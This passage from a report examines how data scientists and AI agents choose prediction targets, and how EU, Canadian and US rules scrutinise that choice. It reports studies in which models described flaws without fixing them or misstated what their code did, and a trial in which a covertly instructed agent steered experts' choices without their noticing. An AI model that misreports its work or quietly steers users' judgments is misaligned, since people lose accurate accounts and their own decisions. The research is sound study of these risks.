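Without a hint, the September models often described the problem in their explanation but didn't fix it in the code. They did this in 57% of child welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. GPT-6 Astra explained the problem in 28 of its 30 child welfare responses and fixed it in none.

One could object that these responses weren't wrong. The request asked for a model of new reports, and the column of new reports contains what was recorded, so a literal reader would predict exactly that. The 150 child welfare responses give this objection some support:

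- 34 had correct code.
- 63 had code that predicted recorded outcomes and a warning that it did not estimate risk without an investigation.
- 23 mentioned the problem but included no such warning.
- 30 neither fixed the problem nor explained it.

Of the 150 responses, 97 either estimated the right quantity or included a warning that they had not. An analyst who read the explanation carefully could have followed up on the warning, but the study ended each conversation after one response. In employment, all 21 responses that described the problem without fixing it included the warning. The objection is weakest for healthcare, where 87 of the 150 responses neither fixed nor explained the problem.

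But the request also included the purpose, which was to inform screening decisions, and a good human analyst should notice that the recorded outcomes don't suit it. A warning also protects people only if somebody acts on it. Once the county installs the code, screeners see a score, but the explanation of its weakness may be in a chat window on someone else's computer.

Some responses were clearly misleading. In one, the model wrote that the county could rank families by their risk "if a case were not screened in", although its code trained on everyone. Among the August models, misleading claims about the target were more common with a plain-language hint (8.1%) than without one (3.8%). Apparently the hint sometimes changed how a model described its code without changing the code. The September models rarely made such claims (2 of 1,350 responses with a plain-language hint and 5 of 450 without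 one).

### How often did the models state their assumptions?

Even the correct procedures assume that the records include everything that influenced past decisions and that some cases of every kind did not receive the intervention. When prompted to train only on cases without the intervention, nearly all the models did so, but few responses mentioned either assumption. At least one appeared in 13 of 534 responses from the August models and 95 of 450 from the September models.

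The September models named an assumption much more often when they had to work out the procedure themselves. In child welfare, with the hint that left the target implicit, they did so in 133 of the 139 responses that Zhang and Coston scored for this. With the direct instruction, they did so in only 54 of 150, and 29 of those came from Claude Opus 5.5. An analyst who gives a model exact instructions may therefore get correct code with less explanation of when it will fail. The scoring was also lenient, since a response could pass by naming a single assumption without considering whether it was plausible.

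### Can one trust the scores?

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored all the responses, including its own, since it was one of the six August models. One of the researchers checked its scoring by hand on samples of the responses. The two agreed on whether the code was correct in all 250 responses checked from the August models and in 170 of 171 from the September models. This agreement is reassuring, although only one person did the hand scoring.

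The scores for explanations are less certain. In the main September sample, the researcher and the scoring model agreed in 95 of 105 cases on whether the response had explained the problem. The scoring model rated all 105 explanations as accurate descriptions of their code, but the researcher found three inaccurate. The 57% figure for child welfare could therefore be off by several percentage points, but an error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion.

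Zhang and Coston also asked the August models whether their own code dealt with the problem. For child welfare responses, each model had to rate its confidence as a percentage, or answer "N/A" if its approach didn't attempt to avoid the distortion. The models answered "N/A" for 306 of 410 responses with wrong code and 104 of 830 with correct code, so asking would have exposed about three quarters of the errors. When the researchers offered categories such as "somewhat confident" instead of percentages, the models often assessed the same code differently.

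### The outcome was already chosen

The experiment covers a small part of problem formulation. Every request named the column to predict, so no model had to decide whether new reports are a good measure of harm or whether cost is a good measure of illness. A healthcare response could get full marks and still repeat the mistake that Obermeyer and colleagues exposed. Zhang and Coston leave several validity problems for later studies, including proxy outcomes and differences between the training data and the people scored.

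They also didn't observe any analysts. They recommend that analysts state the target in words and as a formula, identify the past decision, specify which records to train on, and then check the code itself. This advice follows from their results, but they haven't tested it in practice, and it assumes the analyst already understands decision dependency.

People with less expertise may find it hard to do that checking. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a study in which 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science used the same AI agent for a company's hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work closely, and they finished less as a result.

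### Experts who followed a coin flip

Even experts may give up more of the formulation than they realize. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report Anthropic's randomized trial of its own coding agent, Claude Code. They asked 50 people experienced in estimating causes and effects to evaluate an advisory service for an invented farming cooperative. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the service would need to raise productivity by about 3–4% to justify extending it.

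In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the board hadn't defined productivity, so each analyst had to choose between crop yield per hectare and yield per unit of operating cost. Before making a recommendation, they also had to choose a method of comparison, whether to assess all members or only the farms that had enrolled, and whether to weight farms equally or by production.

The first choice resembles Hand's example of miles per gallon and gallons per mile. Suppose farms that use the service grow 5% more and spend 4% more per hectare. The 5% rise in yield per hectare is enough for the board, but yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1% (1.05/1.04), which is too little.

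KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The analysts didn't know this. Hidden instructions assigned the agent its side and told it to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Zhang and Coston report that the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The rate was 92% for the choice of productivity measure. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

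The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service just from the coin flips on the analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This suggests the agent influenced the advice to the board mainly through the choice of what to measure and how.

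More than half of the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Interviewing these analysts about how they picked their target, as Guerdan and colleagues did with fifteen data scientists, would probably not have revealed how much the agent contributed.

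Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the researchers had chosen two defensible options. The trial compared agents favouring one option with agents favouring the other, so it can't show whether the analysts would have resisted a persuasive human colleague any better. The analysts had no farms of their own at stake, and might have argued more if they had. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

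The agent seems to have improved the technical work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with it and 55% of those done without it. But the second group was not randomly assigned. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that it consisted of 11 people who had chosen to work without AI, so the 55% is probably six people.

### Same data, different answers

Replacing the human analyst with AI doesn't produce a single objective answer either. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI agents test one hypothesis on each of three datasets. The hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI help makes programmers slower, and that ideology and policy views are more closely linked in people who watch more television news. The researchers specified in advance the quantity to estimate,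 but the agents decided how to clean the data, which variables to control for and which statistical model to use.

A second AI system checked each analysis for serious faults and approved 3,303 of 4,946. Even the approved analyses disagreed; for example, some estimated a positive effect in the television data and others a negative one. Human analysts also disagree. When 29 teams studied the same referee data, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't.

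The wording of the instructions also affected the agents' conclusions. Telling the agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had only a modest effect, but encouraging them to search for supporting results had a large one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among agents given the strongest encouragement than among agents told that the hypothesis was implausible, depending on the dataset. The automatic check narrowed this gap but did not remove it.

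Bertran and colleagues used models that are now more than a year old, so newer ones may produce fewer faulty analyses. But better models wouldn't necessarily agree with each other. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which describes a similar experiment with 150 agents and stock-market data, points out that many empirical questions have no single best specification.

Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity of interest, so their results mostly concern choices made after problem formulation. If agents also choose the target, their conclusions can differ more, and someone can more easily generate 50 formulations and report only the most convenient one. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the prompts and the full range of results. A hospital could adapt this by asking many agents to turn "patients who need extra care" into a target, then checking, as Watson-Daniels and colleagues did,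 how much the list of selected patients changes from one target to another.

### Negotiating with a model

In Passi and Barocas's account, negotiation depends on people wanting or knowing different things. DeepNetwork's technology chief and data scientists disagreed about which mistakes mattered, and senior colleagues on the car-finance project knew enough about borrowers to stop Alex from altering their incomes.

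A language model can supply some of that general knowledge, and may raise an objection that a small team would have missed. But it won't lose customers or bear any other consequences of the result. In Anthropic's trial, a coin flip decided its position. In ordinary use, its position comes from its training and the wording of the request, and the analyst usually can't tell which. When two departments argue over a target, the analyst at least learns that it favours one of them, but an analyst who accepts an agent's suggestion in a few seconds may never learn that the target was open to dispute.

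If many organizations use the same model, they may also settle on the same target only because the model favours it. IT之家 reports that the researchers behind the trial warn of this kind of false consensus. They suggest that agents present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough by itself, since analysts in the trial often abandoned a view they had already formed.

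One advantage of working with an agent is that the conversation leaves a transcript, which can help show later how a target was chosen. Passi, by contrast, had to reconstruct much of the car-finance project from what people remembered months afterwards. Organizations would have to keep these transcripts, because the analysts' own explanations left out most of what the agent did.

They could also invite more people into the conversation. Zhang and Coston's shortest prompt did not mention that an investigation may protect a child from later harm. A call screener could have supplied that fact without knowing any statistics.

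## Do laws and official procedures examine the choice of target?

The protocol and guidebook for public agencies are voluntary. Three official instruments carry more weight: the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

Suppose the hypothetical firm whose managers overlooked 20 good workers in group B trains a model on those managers' ratings and uses it to score job applicants. The table summarizes how the three differ in their answers for this model.

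| | EU AI Act | Canada's directive | US Uniform Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the firm state the target? | Yes | Only as part of describing the system | Yes, if it validates the model against ratings |
| Must it justify using ratings? | It must state what the ratings are supposed to measure | No specific question | Yes, if the model selects groups at clearly different rates |
| Does anyone outside check before use? | Not usually | Yes, above the lowest impact level | No |
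| Does it apply in December 2026? | Not yet | Yes, but only to federal institutions | Yes, but the government plans to withdraw it |

### The EU: stating what the data are supposed to measure

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has special rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The provider, which could be a software vendor or an employer that builds its own model, must meet the data requirements.

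The duties listed in the European Commission's *Article 10* cover design choices, the origin of the data, labelling, and whether the data are suitable. They also cover "the formulation of assumptions", particularly about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This last duty is close to Jacobs and Wallach's advice to write down a measurement model.

The hiring firm would have to state its assumption that a manager's rating measures how well someone works. Because ratings are personal data, the firm would also have to consider why managers originally made them, which could cast doubt on that assumption. If managers used the ratings to divide a fixed bonus budget, they could give high ratings to only a few people, however well everyone worked.

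But the firm might write "ratings reflect job performance" without testing that assumption. The article also requires the firm to assess whether its data are suitable and to examine them for bias. However, it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough, and it doesn't require a second measure of performance or a comparison with other targets.

Providers must also keep technical documentation that explains their main design choices and what they built the system to optimize. For hiring systems, the provider normally checks its own compliance, and authorities can ask for the documents later. So an outsider may not read the firm's assumption about ratings unless something goes wrong.

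None of this binds the firm yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. It postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as the hiring model, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay should give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the legal requirements into working procedures. Those standards could determine whether a provider must test its assumptions or only record them.

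### Canada: many questions, but few about the target

Canada's directive covers systems that federal institutions use to make or support administrative decisions about people. *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extended it in 2023 to internal services such as hiring. A federal department that built the same hiring model as a private firm would therefore have duties under the directive, though the firm would not.

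The April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to check that their data are relevant, accurate and up to date, and to test the data and the model for unintended bias. "Relevant" could mean that managers' ratings must be a good measure of performance or, more leniently, only that they have something to do with work. The Secretariat revised the directive in 2025, as IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List* notes.

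Departments must also complete an impact assessment. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The questions cover the reasons for automation, the algorithm, the decision, its effects on people, and the source and quality of the data. The description does not mention target variables or proxies.

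The answers produce a score that determines how much outside scrutiny the system gets. Under the 2023 text, a department needs no peer review at Level I, one outside review at Levels II and III, and review by at least two experts at Level IV. A reviewer who knows about hiring might well question the ratings. But the score depends on factors such as how serious and reversible the decision is, so choosing a poor proxy doesn't in itself make a review more likely.

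Some features of the scoring could even prevent a review. The maximum risk score is 169, and Level I covers scores up to 25% of that. A department with 49 points is at 29%, which is Level II. But if it also earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risks, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score, leaving about 42 points, or just under 25%. It could thus avoid peer review through good audit trails and privacy measures that have nothing to do with the target. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question is also supposed to choose the option with the lowest score, so on a question about risk, not knowing counts the same as having established that the risk is low.

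### What one completed assessment left out

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows that a department can answer every question in an assessment without examining its target. The published assessment covers a model for clearing a backlog of employment insurance claims. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer may need to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these tasks come in each year, and the number rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

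The model predicts whether a recalculation would increase the person's benefit rate, decrease it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the claims in the "no change" group and have officers concentrate on the others. The assessment states both the target and the goal, which is to prioritize cases with "a significant impact on claimants or the EI program".

These don't quite match, because the three categories record the direction of a change but not its size, so an underpayment of $2 a week counts the same as one of $100. The department may have had good reasons for this choice, but none of the questions on the form concerned it. Asked whether it had considered non-automated alternatives, the department said yes and explained its preference for automation with a paragraph about reducing the backlog. The same paragraph appears in five other answers, including the one on why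 the system would have little effect on people's rights.

The department also says that the model identifies unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. If this means that 90% of the claims it puts in that group belong there, closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit, some of them with too little. If it means that the model finds 90% of all unchanged claims, the number of people with the wrong benefit could be much higher or lower. The department rated the economic impact as "little to no impact". The system was assessed at Level I, so it needed no peer review.

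One safeguard does address a weakness in the data. Officers recalculate a random sample of the claims that the model would leave unchanged, which can reveal mistakes that nobody would otherwise look for. The department also recalculates a claim if the claimant asks about it.

The form didn't prompt this department to compare its target with its goal. This was a single assessment on an older version of the form, so it can't show how departments usually answer.

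### The US: validating the model against the ratings

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to an employer that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance, so they were in effect poor proxies for ability.

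Seven years later, four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1978). The guidelines concern procedures with an adverse impact, which select people of one race, sex or ethnic group at a substantially lower rate than others. As a rule of thumb, agencies treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the hiring model recommends 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, group B's rate is three-fifths of group A's, so the firm would need evidence that the model is valid.

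The Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies* (2008) allows three kinds of evidence:

- Criterion-related validity: data show that scores predict, or are significantly correlated with, important elements of work behaviour.
- Content validity: the procedure is a representative sample of the job, such as a typing test for a typist.
- Construct validity: the procedure measures a characteristic that is important for doing the job well.

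The firm would probably choose the first. A model that reads application forms doesn't resemble most jobs in the way that a typing test resembles typing. Construct validation would suit an abstract quality such as leadership, but the Uniform Guidelines call it "an extensive and arduous effort" involving a series of studies.

In a criterion-related study, the criterion is the measure of job performance against which an employer checks its selection procedure. Employers in 1978 typically had a written test and a separate set of ratings, so they learned something new from a correlation between the two. The hiring firm built its model from the ratings, so the model's predictions could correlate highly with more ratings by the same managers even if those managers were judging performance wrongly.

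The Guidelines' technical standards for criterion-related studies warn that supervisors' ratings can be biased, and call on employers to develop rating methods carefully and check for anything that unfairly alters a group's scores. The Supreme Court had raised a similar problem in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), where a paper mill had validated its tests against supervisors' rankings of employees. The Court objected that nobody could tell what standards the supervisors had used.

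So the hiring firm would have to defend the ratings as well as the model, for instance by comparing the ratings with how often each worker's customers return. Of the three instruments, only the Guidelines directly address the flaw in this firm's target.

However, they don't require a validity study if an employer's procedure has no adverse impact. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied selected Black patients at a higher rate than White patients, so under a similar rule, the hospital could have kept using cost as the target without examining that choice.

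### Can a different target be a less discriminatory alternative?

Even a valid procedure can break the law if the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the worker first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt such an alternative.

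A model trained on a different target could be such an alternative. Suppose a rejected applicant proposes predicting whether a worker's customers return, and this model recommends 50 people from each group. The disparity disappears, so the case depends on whether the new model is equally effective.

If the court measures effectiveness by the managers' ratings, the applicant's model looks worse than one trained to predict those ratings, but it may look better if the court uses an independent record of good work. The applicant therefore has to show that the employer's target is flawed, even though the employer holds most of the records that could prove it.

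The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion issued on 9 June, would make this harder. It says the alternative must serve the employer's goals "just as well", including on cost, and that a reasonable doubt about its cost or effectiveness should count in the employer's favour. It would also give employers wide latitude to define their goals. An employer could say it wants people its managers will rate highly, which would make ratings the natural measure.

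### Federal enforcement in 2026

In April 2025, before the opinion appeared, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. The opinion declares the Guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that liability based on unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Its example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better.

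The opinion also treats aptitude tests and other selection procedures as presumptively related to the job. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The hiring firm could easily meet that standard without checking whether its employee ratings were right, because it seems rational to prefer applicants who resemble highly rated employees.

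Part of the complaint about the Guidelines is that they are too complex, which is a reasonable concern, especially for small employers. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. But the constitutional argument is about using racial disparities to decide who must justify their procedures, and is not a reason against checking targets. A rule requiring every vendor of hiring software to show that its target is sound, whatever the selection rates, would largely avoid that argument and remove the Guidelines' blind spot, though more companies would have to do the work.

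The opinion describes the Guidelines as still in effect. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private lawsuits and claims under state law. But the government is moving to withdraw the Guidelines. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, although federal agencies must still use job-related procedures. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review.

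In December 2026, the hiring firm has little reason to expect a federal agency to question its ratings, though a rejected applicant could still sue.

### What happened to the targets that the team rejected?

Documentation can be complete without showing how a team chose its target. If CarCorp had filled in an official form, it could have accurately reported that its model predicted whether a credit score was above 500. A reviewer wouldn't have learned that the staff first wanted to predict dealers' decisions and dropped the idea because most dealers didn't report them. Knowing that, the reviewer could have suggested collecting the decisions.

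The Guidelines come closest to requiring such a history. An employer that carries out a validity study should also investigate suitable alternatives with less adverse impact and describe what it found. But these are alternative ways of selecting people, so the description might not include a target that the team abandoned early for lack of data.

Canada could get part of the history with little extra work. Departments already complete the impact assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, but they have to publish only the final version. If the form included a question about the target and departments published both versions, outsiders could compare them, which might reveal a change of target like CarCorp's.

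A more direct answer is a log that records each rejected target, the date, the reason for dropping it, who decided, and any results. The hiring firm's log might contain this entry: "In March we rejected the share of customers who return as a target because records cover only 40% of staff. In those records, group B does as well as group A." Anyone who read it would have a reason to doubt the managers' ratings.

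A firm's lawyers might advise against keeping such a log because, in a disparate-impact case, an entry would help a rejected applicant identify an alternative and argue that the employer knew about it. A voluntary log therefore puts a careful firm at a disadvantage against one that writes nothing down. A legal duty to keep a log would reduce this disadvantage, and lawmakers could also give some credit to firms that investigate the problems they record.

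A log would only need to record changes in what the target stands for, such as the move from dealers' decisions to credit scores. The veterinary data scientist revised the definition of diabetes 20 to 30 times, and a reviewer would learn little from reading about every changed rule. Staff should make the entries as they go, because if they write the log after choosing a target, they may include only weak alternatives that make the final choice look good. Even an honest log would miss options that nobody thought to mention, so a reviewer would still have to ask which other targets the data could support.
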